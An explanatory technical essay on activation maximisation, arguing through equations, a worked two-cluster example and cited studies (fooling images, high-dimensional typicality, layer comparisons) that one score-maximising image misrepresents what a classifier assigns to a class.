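# Multifaceted classes: why one maximising input misrepresents what a classifier assigns to a class

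## Class scores, class regions and the image that maximises a score

An image classifier gives each image one label from a fixed list, such as "goose", "dumbbell" or "bell pepper". Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled photographs. Nobody can tell what a trained network has learned about geese by reading its millions of weights. One indirect way to find out is to compute the image that gets the highest possible score for "goose" and look at it. This procedure is called activation maximisation, and lectures and research papers often present its output as a picture of the class.

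That reading may be wrong because the image with the highest score may not look like an ordinary goose, and because a class may hold several distinct kinds of member, or facets, that one picture cannot show. Bell peppers, for example, can be red or green.

### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an 800 by 600 pixel colour image, which has three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for each pixel, or 1.44 million in all. For each class, the simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Each class has its own set of weights, and the total is its class score, or logit. The lecture works through an image of four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The "cat" weights are 0.2, −0.5,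 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is −96.8. Another set of weights gives a dog score of 437.9, the highest of any class, so the classifier labels the image "dog".

A deep network computes class scores from pixels through many layers of arithmetic. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a network with five convolutional layers, each of which slides small grids of weights across its input and records how strongly each patch matches them. A layer of 4,096 values follows, and then a score for each of 1,000 classes. The network learned from 1.2 million photographs of those classes, and its top label was wrong for 39.7% of new photographs, a respectable error rate in 2013.

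Network features are the values in any layer between the pixels and the scores. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) describe how these change with depth in *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post. Early layers respond to edges and corners, middle layers to components such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees. Features are also better than pixels for comparing images. Li and colleagues show that a partly covered copy of a photograph, a copy shifted by one pixel and a tinted copy can all lie at the same pixel distance from the original.

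One last step turns the scores into probabilities. The softmax function raises the constant *e* to the power of each score, then divides by the sum of the results:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class *c*. In the lecture's example, exponentiating scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label on the training images.

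### The class region

The class region is the set of all inputs to which the classifier gives a particular label. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018), which uses the more common term "decision region", defines it by comparing scores:

$$C_j = \{x : F_j(x) > F_k(x) \text{ for all } k \neq j\}$$

where $F_j(x)$ is the score of class *j* for input *x*. How high the score is does not enter into it. An input with a goose score of 2 belongs to the goose region if every other class scores below 2. An input with a goose score of 40 lies outside if the swan score is 41.

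An image also need not resemble a photograph to belong to a class region. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, define the region over every real-valued array of the right size, and note that the arrays they construct need not look natural or even keep to the usual range of pixel values. Even within that range, nearly all possible images look like television static. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. About 10 to the power 7,398 images of that size are possible, and each of them, ignoring ties, falls into one of the ten regions.

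### Following the gradient

Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation does the reverse. It freezes the weights, starts from some image, often random noise, and computes the gradient of the chosen score with respect to the pixels: for each pixel, how fast the score would rise if that pixel's value went up a little. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also drives training, delivers all these numbers in a single backward pass. The search then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the step as

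$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where *a* is the score or other value to maximise and ε is the step size. The search stops when the score passes some threshold or the steps run out.

The linear classifier shows why this search needs a constraint. Its gradient is the list of weights, which is the same at every image, so each step adds the same pattern and the score rises without limit. If the search considers only images of a fixed overall magnitude, the highest-scoring image is the weight pattern itself, scaled to that magnitude. For the lecture's cat weights, the fourth pixel dominates this image because its weight is at least four times as large as any other.

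Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method and its name in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They applied it to hidden units, which are single values inside a network, rather than to classes. Their networks were small and had learned without labels from handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and from patches of natural scenes (12 by 12). For each unit, they ran the search from nine random images and kept the result with the highest activation. After every gradient step, they rescaled the image so that its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, equalled the average norm of the training examples.

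Most of the starts ended in roughly the same picture, with nearly the same activation. This surprised the researchers, because a unit in the third layer is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have many separate peaks. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or these units came close to having a single peak. If the second explanation were right in general, one picture would be a fair summary of a unit. But after a modest change of scale, to patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single maximum, and they suspected that the method had worked earlier only because the data were so simple.

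Agreement among searches from random starts is also weaker evidence of a single peak than it seems. Images of pure noise are much alike, so searches that start from them may all climb to whichever peak is easiest to reach. Nguyen and colleagues note that one face-detecting unit in CaffeNet, a well-known image classifier, responded to both human and lion faces, and that searches from different random images nonetheless often converge to similar results. Nine matching pictures show where the search tends to go, but there may be other peaks it never reaches.

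### The class images of 2013

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the class scores of a large image classifier. For a class *c* they looked for the image *I* that maximises

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

The second term is the sum of the squared pixel values, multiplied by a number λ that sets how heavily large pixel values are penalised. The researchers kept the trained weights fixed and started the search from an image of all zeros. The network had been trained on zero-centred data, with the average training image subtracted, so zero represented that average, and they added the average image back at the end. The result is a maximising input for the class, but only a local one, because no small change improves it but a better image may exist.

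Because of the centring, the penalty measures squared distance from the average of the whole training set, so it keeps the search near that average rather than near images of geese. Nguyen and colleagues interpret it as a simple Gaussian image prior. An image prior is any penalty, constraint or generative model that keeps a search close to natural images. This one is weak, because static and a photograph with the same norm incur the same penalty. Still, some restraint is necessary, and the 2013 formula remains in use. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) maximises the same expression from a random start and keeps the penalty "to limit unbounded pixel growth".

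Although the classifier's final output is a probability, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score instead. They argued that the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall. With the lecture's scores, for example, keeping the first at 3.2 and lowering the second from 5.1 to −1.7 raises the first class's probability from 0.13 to about 0.99. They also tried maximising the probability, but found the images "not visually prominent".

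Later work leaves that explanation in some doubt. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better-looking images from scores, but suggested that the softmax function may simply be harder to optimise through. The gradient of the probability, which Nguyen and colleagues write out, shows one way this could happen:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial I} = P_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial I} \right)$$

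The factor $P_c$ multiplies the whole expression. With 1,000 classes and a featureless starting image, it may be around 0.001, which makes the first steps about a thousand times smaller. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes this factor and keeps the comparison with other classes, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it works well. Olah and colleagues tried a related reformulation and saw no improvement, though they accept that maximising probabilities makes sense once a strong generative model constrains the image. The reason given in 2013 is plausible, but the poor pictures do not establish it.

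Maximising the score has its own drawback, because the search considers only that score and the scores of rival classes may rise as well. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the hartebeest, an African antelope. An image that maximises the hartebeest score is likely to have a high score for "impala" too, and the impala score could be the higher of the two. An input that maximises a class's score can therefore lie outside that class's region.

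### What one image can show

Simonyan and colleagues called their image "representative of the class", but only in terms of the network's scoring model. In the caption under their examples, they presented it as a merit that "different aspects of class appearance are captured in a single image".

This qualification is easy to overlook. In *What's Going On Inside My Model?*, another Stanford lecture, Katanforoosh imagines a zoo whose staff want to know whether an animal classifier understands what a dog is, and offers the maximising image for "dog" as the answer. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) describe such images as revealing "prototypical patterns" of a class. They generated images with 8,192 steps of search on the raw scores of a network that classifies tissue samples, then had four pathologists label both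 these and real tissue images. Agreement among the pathologists, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.75 on the real images to 0.31 on the generated ones, a large drop if the images show prototypes. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues also caution against treating the images as faithful reconstructions of how the network decides.

The images can still be useful. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated pictures for "dumbbell", with a constraint that made neighbouring pixels correlate as they do in photographs, the dumbbells had a weightlifter's arm attached. They guessed that the training set might contain no dumbbell without one. The picture is good evidence that an arm raises the dumbbell score, but finding out how many dumbbell photographs include an arm requires looking at the photographs.

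The first claim to test is that the maximising input is atypical, meaning far from any input the data source commonly produces for the class. Erhan and colleagues found a hint of this when they drew samples from one of their networks with a chosen unit switched on. The samples looked much more like real digits and patches than the maximised images did. The second claim is that one image cannot show several facets of a class. Olah and colleagues observe that a dog classifier should recognise both close-ups of faces and wider profile shots, yet optimisation "generally gives us just one extremely positive example". Either claim could hold without the other. A class with one kind of member might still have an atypical top-scoring image, and the top-scoring image for a class with two kinds might be typical but show only one of them.

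The 2013 caption suggests that one image can show several aspects of a class at once, which is an objection to the claim about facets. That may be true, but a viewer can't tell from the image whether those aspects occur together in each member of the class or separately in different members. An image with red and green patches fits a class of two-coloured peppers just as well as a class in which each pepper is either red or green.

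People use the image that maximises a class score to answer three different questions: what raises the score most, what members of the class usually look like, and what the whole class region contains. Activation maximisation addresses the first question directly, though imperfectly, and some applications need only that answer. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* uses the maximised score to estimate how well a model has learned a class, which doesn't require a recognisable image.

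What members usually look like depends on how common each image is, and a classifier does not compute that. Nguyen and colleagues split the joint probability of an image *x* and a class *c* into two factors:

$$p(x, c) = p(x)\, p(c \mid x)$$

The classifier gives only $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of the class given the image. The other factor, $p(x)$, has to come from the data or from a model of the data. An image can have a class probability close to 1 even if no camera would ever produce it. Even for a class of two clusters, which is simple enough to work through by hand, the highest-scoring input can be unlike the typical ones.

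A class region is a set of inputs, and a maximising input is at most one point in it. The goose region includes geese on water, geese in flight, the occasional swan that the classifier mistakes for a goose, and any static whose goose score is higher than its scores for the other 999 classes.

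## A class with two clusters, worked by hand

When each input is a point $(x_1, x_2)$ in the plane, we can work out every step of activation maximisation exactly. The example below also specifies the data source in full, so we know which points are typical.

Class A has two equally common facets, one clustered around the point (−3, 2) and the other around (3, 2). Class B has a single cluster around (0, −2). Within each cluster, the two coordinates are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped) with variance 1. The source produces A and B equally often. Class A could stand for bell peppers, with $x_1$ running from green to red and $x_2$ measuring how pepper-like the shape is.

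### The exact score

The best possible classifier for this source follows from the two probability densities:

$$p(x \mid A) = \frac{1}{4\pi}\left(e^{-\frac{(x_1+3)^2 + (x_2-2)^2}{2}} + e^{-\frac{(x_1-3)^2 + (x_2-2)^2}{2}}\right)$$

$$p(x \mid B) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-\frac{x_1^2 + (x_2+2)^2}{2}}$$

Because the classes are equally common, the odds that *x* belongs to A rather than B are the first density divided by the second. The terms in $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ appear in both and cancel. What remains is $e^{-4.5} \cosh(3x_1)\, e^{4x_2}$, where cosh *u* is the average of $e^u$ and $e^{-u}$. The logarithm of this is the log-odds:

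$$s(x) = \log\cosh(3x_1) + 4x_2 - 4.5$$

If class A gets the score *s* and class B gets a constant score of 0, softmax gives exactly the right probabilities, with $P_A = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The class region of A consists of all points where *s* is above 0.

Fixing B's score at 0 is a choice, and it makes A's score the evidence for A over B. Adding log *p*(*x* | B) to both scores would leave every probability unchanged, but A's score would then be log *p*(*x* | A), which peaks at the two clusters. Training on labels constrains only the differences between scores, so it does not favour the version that peaks at the clusters.

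Real members of A have an average score of 11.8. In the right-hand cluster, $x_1$ is rarely near zero, so log cosh(3$x_1$) is almost exactly 3$x_1$ − 0.69, and the score is about 3$x_1$ + 4$x_2$ − 5.19. Its mean is 9 + 8 − 5.19, or 11.8. Its variance is 9 + 16 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The left-hand cluster is a mirror image, so its mean and standard deviation are the same.

### A score with no maximum

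The gradient of the score is

$$\nabla s = (3\tanh(3x_1),\; 4)$$

The second component of the score's gradient is 4 everywhere, so raising $x_2$ by 1 always adds 4 to the score, and no point has the highest score. The point (3, 1000) scores about 4,004, and (3, 2000) scores about 8,004.

The classifier is correct here. If one of the two classes produced a point at (3, 1000), that class would almost certainly be A, because the point is even further from B. The score measures how strongly a point indicates A rather than B, so it can be very high even for a point that neither class ever produces. Nguyen and colleagues interpret a search without a penalty as one that treats all images as equally likely, so nothing keeps the search near the data.

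### The penalty chooses the picture

Now subtract the 2013 penalty, λ times the squared norm, and maximise

$$\log\cosh(3x_1) + 4x_2 - 4.5 - \lambda(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives two separate equations:

$$x_2 = \frac{2}{\lambda}, \qquad 3\tanh(3x_1) = 2\lambda x_1$$

The second equation always has the solution $x_1 = 0$. Near zero, its left side rises with slope 9 and its right side with slope 2λ, so when λ is below 4.5 there are two more solutions, at equal distances on either side of zero. These two are the maxima, and the point $x_1 = 0$ between them is not. When λ is 4.5 or more, $x_1 = 0$ is the only solution.

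| λ | Maximising input | Score | Probability of A | Distance to nearest cluster centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (±15, 20) | 119.8 | almost exactly 1 | 21.6 |
| 0.5 | about (±3, 4) | 19.8 | almost exactly 1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | about (±1.5, 2) | 7.3 | 0.999 | 1.5 |
| 5 | (0, 0.4) | −2.9 | 0.05 | 3.4 |

For comparison, half of the real members of A lie within 1.2 of their cluster's centre and 99% within about 3.0. At λ = 0.1 the point is far from both clusters, and its score is more than 21 standard deviations above the average for real members. At λ = 0.5 or 1 the result is a plausible member of A. At λ = 5 it falls midway between the clusters, a blend of the two facets, and the classifier assigns it to B with probability about 0.95. Once λ exceeds about 2.4, the maximising input for A lies in B's region.

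All four rows come from the same classifier, so the differences between them are entirely due to λ. No value of λ returns a cluster centre. For small λ the solutions lie on the line from the origin through (3, 4), which never comes closer than 1.2 to the centre at (3, 2). The solution is that close when λ is about 0.74, but choosing this value requires knowing where the clusters are, which the picture was supposed to show.

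The quantity being maximised matters as much as the penalty. In the tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) maximise the logarithm of the class probability instead of the score. In the two-cluster example with λ = 0.1, this moves the answer from (±15, 20) to about (±0.94, 1.26), where the probability of A is only 0.94. The logarithm of a probability can't exceed 0, so once the probability is near 1 there is little left to gain, and even a light penalty stops the search. The result's score of 2.7 is almost two standard deviations below the average member's, so it is now atypical in the other direction.

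Montavon and colleagues also propose replacing the penalty with a model of the data density, *p*(*x*). By Bayes' rule, the sum of log *p*(A | *x*) and log *p*(*x*) equals log *p*(*x* | A) plus a constant, so the search is now for the most probable member of the class. In the plane, the two maxima match the cluster centres to many decimal places, but a single search still returns only one of them.

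They tried three constraints on a small network that classified handwritten digits: a squared-distance penalty centred on the average image of the class, a learned density and a learned image generator. The network classified every resulting image with full certainty, but only the density and the generator gave sharp, realistic digits. Larger networks show a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues compare images that seven published methods, each with its own image prior, produced for the same classes of a single network, CaffeNet. For "bell pepper", several hand-designed priors gave scattered fragments of pepper, while a learned generator gave more natural colours and a more coherent overall structure.

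The blend at λ = 5 appears only because the penalty is so heavy, but images can mix facets for another reason. *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning* (2016) derives the score-maximising image for a network built from an explicit model of how objects and their poses generate pictures. Each patch of the image can take whichever pose raises the score most there, and the solution is the sum of these patches, so it superimposes several poses of the object. The 2013 caption about "different aspects of class appearance" in one image fits this account. This kind of mixture cannot arise in our example because a point in the plane has no patches.

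### The starting point chooses the cluster

When λ is below 4.5 there are two equally good answers, and the search has to end at one of them. Each step changes the first coordinate by

$$\epsilon\,(3\tanh(3x_1) - 2\lambda x_1)$$

where ε is the step size. Unless the steps are very large, this never changes the sign of $x_1$. A search that starts at (0.01, −5) ends on the right, and one that starts at (−0.01, −5) ends on the left. The starting value of $x_2$ makes no difference.

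Simonyan and colleagues started from the zero image, which in this example lies exactly on the dividing line. The gradient there has no sideways component, so the search climbs straight along the line and, with λ = 1, stops at (0, 2), the mean of class A. The classifier correctly gives this point a 0.97 probability of belonging to A, yet members are 45 times less dense there than at a cluster centre. In a real network, rounding errors or a slight asymmetry would soon push the search to one side. If 90% of class A belonged to the right-hand cluster and λ were still 1, the dividing line would move to about $x_1$ = −0.48, and every search from zero would end at the more common facet.

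Random starts help only if they fall on both sides of the line. With starts spread evenly around zero, the chance that nine searches all reach the same cluster is 1 in 256. But if the starting values of $x_1$ averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, about one search in 30,000 would reach the left-hand cluster. Similarly, noise images may differ in thousands of pixels but hardly at all in the direction that separates the facets.

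### Scores far from the data in trained networks

A small neural network with four rectified linear units (ReLUs), two for each coordinate, can closely approximate the example's score *s*. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so |3$x_1$| is the sum of a ReLU applied to 3$x_1$ and another applied to −3$x_1$. The term log cosh(3$x_1$) differs from |3$x_1$| − 0.69 by at most 0.69. A general theorem about ReLU networks explains why extreme confidence far from the data is so common.

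Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved it in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. It covers networks whose only nonlinear operations are ReLUs, a variant called leaky ReLUs, and max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within region *l*, the list of class scores is an affine function, a matrix times the input plus a constant:

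$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l$$

Each row of the matrix $V^l$ holds the weights for one class. The theorem assumes that no region's matrix has two identical rows. Then for almost every input *x* and every ε > 0, there is a scaling factor α > 0 and a class *k* for which

$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

and the probability of that class tends to 1 as α grows. In other words, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes the network almost certain of some class.

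The proof follows a ray outward from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region can't re-enter it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in one. From there on, each class score changes at a constant rate as α increases. Because no two rows are identical, ties for the fastest-rising score occur only on a negligible set of directions. In every other direction, one class's score eventually exceeds all the others by a margin that grows linearly with α, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

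Hein and colleagues call the condition on the rows very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it. However, the theorem doesn't specify which class a ray leads to. In the two-cluster example, rays pointing upwards lead to A and rays pointing steeply downwards lead to B. A search for the highest score of a chosen class can also choose its direction, so it moves outward without limit if that score keeps rising along even one ray.

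The theorem does not apply directly to images whose pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, because a ray soon leaves the set of valid images. A continuous score on a bounded box has a maximum, but it need not be near the data. If both coordinates in the example had to lie between −6 and 6, the highest-scoring points would be the corners (±6, 6). Their score of 36.8 would still be five standard deviations above the average member's score.

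Hein and colleagues tested the scaling on four standard image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), and small photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They scaled up images of uniform random noise, found the smallest factor that brought a network to 99.9% confidence, and recorded the median factor over 10,000 trials. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid range and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence. They repeated the test on networks trained to give low confidence on noise and on the nearby variations of it that raised confidence most.

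| Dataset | Median scaling factor, ordinary network | Still above 95% within the valid range, ordinary network | The same, noise-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The effect appeared within the range of valid pixel values in nearly every trial on ordinary networks, even though the proof assumes an unlimited input space. The special training reduced the effect greatly on three datasets but only by about half on SVHN.

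Other designs behave differently far from the data. In a radial basis function network, each score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on training examples. Hein and colleagues proved that far from all the examples the bumps vanish and every class becomes about equally probable. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread, also limits growth. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) found that in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit, but a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for every training set. In their small experiments on curves, ordinary ReLU networks continued in a straight line beyond the data, while those with layer normalisation levelled off. A bounded score can still be highest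 far from the data, so layer normalisation limits how extreme the score gets but doesn't make the maximising input typical.

Several proposed remedies limit confidence but don't determine where the score is highest. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that treating the weights as uncertain, even approximately, keeps confidence from approaching 1 far from the training data. Their follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), found that such networks can still be too confident there, and added a component whose uncertainty grows faster with distance. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score eventually exceeds those of the original classes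 as the input moves away from the data. The goose score may still rise without limit in such a network, as long as the extra class's score rises faster. The extra class would therefore affect a search that maximises the goose probability, but not one that maximises the raw goose score.

### Typical inputs in 150,528 dimensions

In the plane, a search using the true data density would find the cluster centres, which are typical members, since about 12% of a cluster lies within 0.5 of its centre. In a space with as many dimensions as an image has values, even the most probable point is atypical.

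A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 150,528 values. Suppose each value were drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the whole image was a draw from a standard Gaussian. Its squared distance from the centre would be a sum of 150,528 squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2. This sum has a mean of 150,528 and a standard deviation of about 549, so the distance is about 388, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. All but about 2 in 100,000 draws lie between 385 and 391 from the centre.

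*SunBURST* (2026), a paper on a method for Bayesian computation, gives the distribution of the distance *r* in *d* dimensions:

$$p(r) \propto r^{d-1} e^{-r^2/2}$$

The first factor reflects how much room there is at distance *r*, and in high dimensions there is almost none near the centre. The second is the density, which is highest at the centre. Their product peaks at a distance of $\sqrt{d-1}$, and its spread stays at about 0.71 however large *d* becomes. This spread is 24% of the radius in 10 dimensions, 2.2% in 1,000 and about 0.2% in 150,528. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) states the Gaussian annulus theorem, which makes this precise. For any β up to $\sqrt{n}$, all but at most $3e^{-c\beta^2}$ of a standard Gaussian in *n* dimensions lies within β of the distance $\sqrt{n}$, where *c* is a fixed positive constant.

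The density at the centre is more than 10^32,686 times the density at an ordinary draw. If the points were displayed as images, with 0 as mid-grey, the most probable point would be a blank grey square and every draw would look like static. Vowels (2022) describes a similarly surprising result from the United States Air Force in *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal*. Gilbert Daniels looked for the average man among 4,063 and found nobody close to average on all ten body measurements. Vowels argues that in high dimensions a point very close to the mean should count as an outlier.

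The two-cluster example extends to this setting if every input gets another 150,526 coordinates, each following a standard Gaussian in both A and B. These coordinates carry no information about the class, so they cancel from the log-odds and *s* stays the same, but any penalty above zero pulls them all to 0. Even if λ is chosen so that the first two coordinates have typical values, the maximising input is about 388 away from almost every real member.

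Distance alone can mislead here, because two real members are typically about 549 apart, which is further than either is from the centre. The centre differs from every member in its length and its density. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) describes a test based on this idea that accepts inputs whose log-density is close to the distribution's average log-density. The centre fails because its density is too high. The right length isn't enough to make a point typical, as noted in *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers*. An image with one value of 388 and zeros everywhere else has the right length, but a standard Gaussian would practically never produce one like it.

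Photographs don't lie in a thin shell as Gaussian noise does. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network to estimate the log probability of 64 by 64 pixel photographs. To check the estimates, they trained two networks on non-overlapping parts of the training data, and the two gave each image almost the same value. The log probabilities covered a broad range, from densely textured images at the low end to sparse ones at the high end, whereas samples from a Gaussian would have nearly equal log probabilities. A fairly high probability therefore doesn't mean that a photograph is unusual.

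The images that a generative model rates as most probable are still unusual. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for images to which diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, assign especially high probability. They found blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on how much noise was present when the search took over from ordinary sampling, although the training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, none of the 512 ordinary samples at each noise level was as probable as the image from the search. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its estimated probability, and more blur raised it further. These are the models' estimates, and the true density of photographs may differ. But a search that adds such a model to a class score, and only maximises the total, is biased towards pictures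 with less detail than real members of the class.

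## Unrecognisable images that receive near-certain class scores

In the two-cluster example, the highest scores lay far from any member of the class. With image classifiers, we can check by eye for something similar. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would assign to a chosen class with a probability close to 1. Most of the results looked like static or abstract patterns, not the recognisable pictures they had hoped for. The network labelled one patch of static "lion" with near certainty.

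### Evolving an image for every class

They tested two networks. LeNet classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and got 0.94% of new ones wrong. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Its top label was wrong for 42.6% of new photographs, an error rate close to that of the best networks of 2012.

The main search method was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs a network's outputs but not its gradients. It stores the best image found so far for each class. At every step, it copies a randomly chosen stored image, randomly alters the copy and computes the copy's class probabilities. If the copy has a higher probability for any class than the image stored there, it replaces that image.

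How the algorithm randomly alters an image depends on how it encodes the image. The direct encoding is a list of pixel values that starts as noise, and mutations change individual values independently. The indirect encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small formula that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. It combines functions such as sine waves and Gaussian curves, so one mutation can change the whole picture, and the results tend to be symmetrical or repetitive. People had already used this encoding to breed recognisable pictures on a website called PicBreeder by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The encoding could therefore produce images that both people and AlexNet recognise.

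| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median probability of the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The digit images looked nothing like handwritten digits. The direct encoding failed for most ImageNet classes, although it reached a score of at least 99% for 45 of them. The CPPN median score of 88.11% is similar to AlexNet's scores for real photographs.

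Dogs and cats were the hardest classes for the CPPN search. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AlexNet learned these animals better because ImageNet has so many pictures of them. They also suggest that an image that scores high for one breed of spaniel tends to score high for other breeds, which lowers the probability of each. If the second explanation is right, the low probabilities don't mean the network is better at rejecting unnatural images of dogs.

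Many of the CPPN images make some sense once the viewer knows the class. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. The search only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, and it often repeated them many times. When the researchers erased some of the copies, the class probability often fell slightly. Extra stitching adds evidence for "baseball" much as a larger $x_2$ adds evidence for class A in the worked example.

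Gradient ascent on the class probability, starting from the average training image plus a little noise, also produced mostly unrecognisable images with probabilities of 99.99%. Penalising large pixel values made the images more recognisable but lowered the probabilities slightly. Because three quite different searches all found such images, the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one method.

Some of these images receive the same label from more than one network. When the researchers evolved images on one copy of AlexNet and tested them on another that differed only in its random starting weights, the two copies gave the same top label about 64% of the time. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, agreed about 20% of the time, far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

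Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that class regions extend far beyond the training examples, so an image deep inside a region can get a very high probability without being near any photograph.

Separate runs of the search often produced different images for the same class. Most of these images resemble no real member of the class, so they are not different facets of it. They are evidence that many unrelated patterns can push the probability close to 1, which is a reason not to treat any one of them as *the* picture of the class.

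### Adding a class for the fooling images

To try to fix this, the researchers added these images, which they called fooling images, to the dataset as an extra class. They then trained a new network on the enlarged dataset and ran the search again.

Retraining with an extra class for fooling images did not help on MNIST. The class began with 6,000 images and grew by 1,000 in each round. By the fifteenth network it made up a quarter of the training set, yet the search still found unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% probability.

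On ImageNet they added 9,000 images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, and the median probability reached by the search fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the new network had learned to detect the CPPN style more than unrecognisable images. It put 45 of 70 *recognisable* pictures from PicBreeder in the fooling class. The researchers suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits, which would explain why the remedy worked only on ImageNet. The second search also used CPPNs, so the improvement may not extend to images from other searches.

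### Comparing the layers

An image can look strange to a person and still affect a network much as a photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024) by comparing how the layers of an unaltered network respond to optimised images and to photographs. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images show almost anything while its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

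They generated an image for each class of Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. In each layer they computed the rank correlation between the network features of two inputs, which is high if the same units tend to be strongly active for both. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and pairs of one photograph and one optimised image for the same class. If the average correlations are $r_{\text{same}}$, $r_{\text{diff}}$ and $r_{\text{opt}}$, the scale they used amounts to

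$$\frac{r_{\text{opt}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

A value of 1 means the optimised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

The value was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a "cat" image was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third, where some rise is expected because the search maximises a value in the last layer. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

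Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network processes optimised images along different paths from photographs, so the images do not explain how it handles photographs. They accept that differences in the earliest layers would be harmless, since an image could have odd textures and still contain the right parts. The mismatch in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, is harder to dismiss. However, the correlation across a whole layer can be low even when part of the processing is shared. For example, an image filled with cat faces might activate the right units along with many others.

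This comparison is evidence that the optimised images are atypical, and it has little to do with facets. Each photograph also shows only one facet of its class, yet the score is defined so that photographs average 1. An optimised image that was a typical example of one facet should therefore score well above 0.

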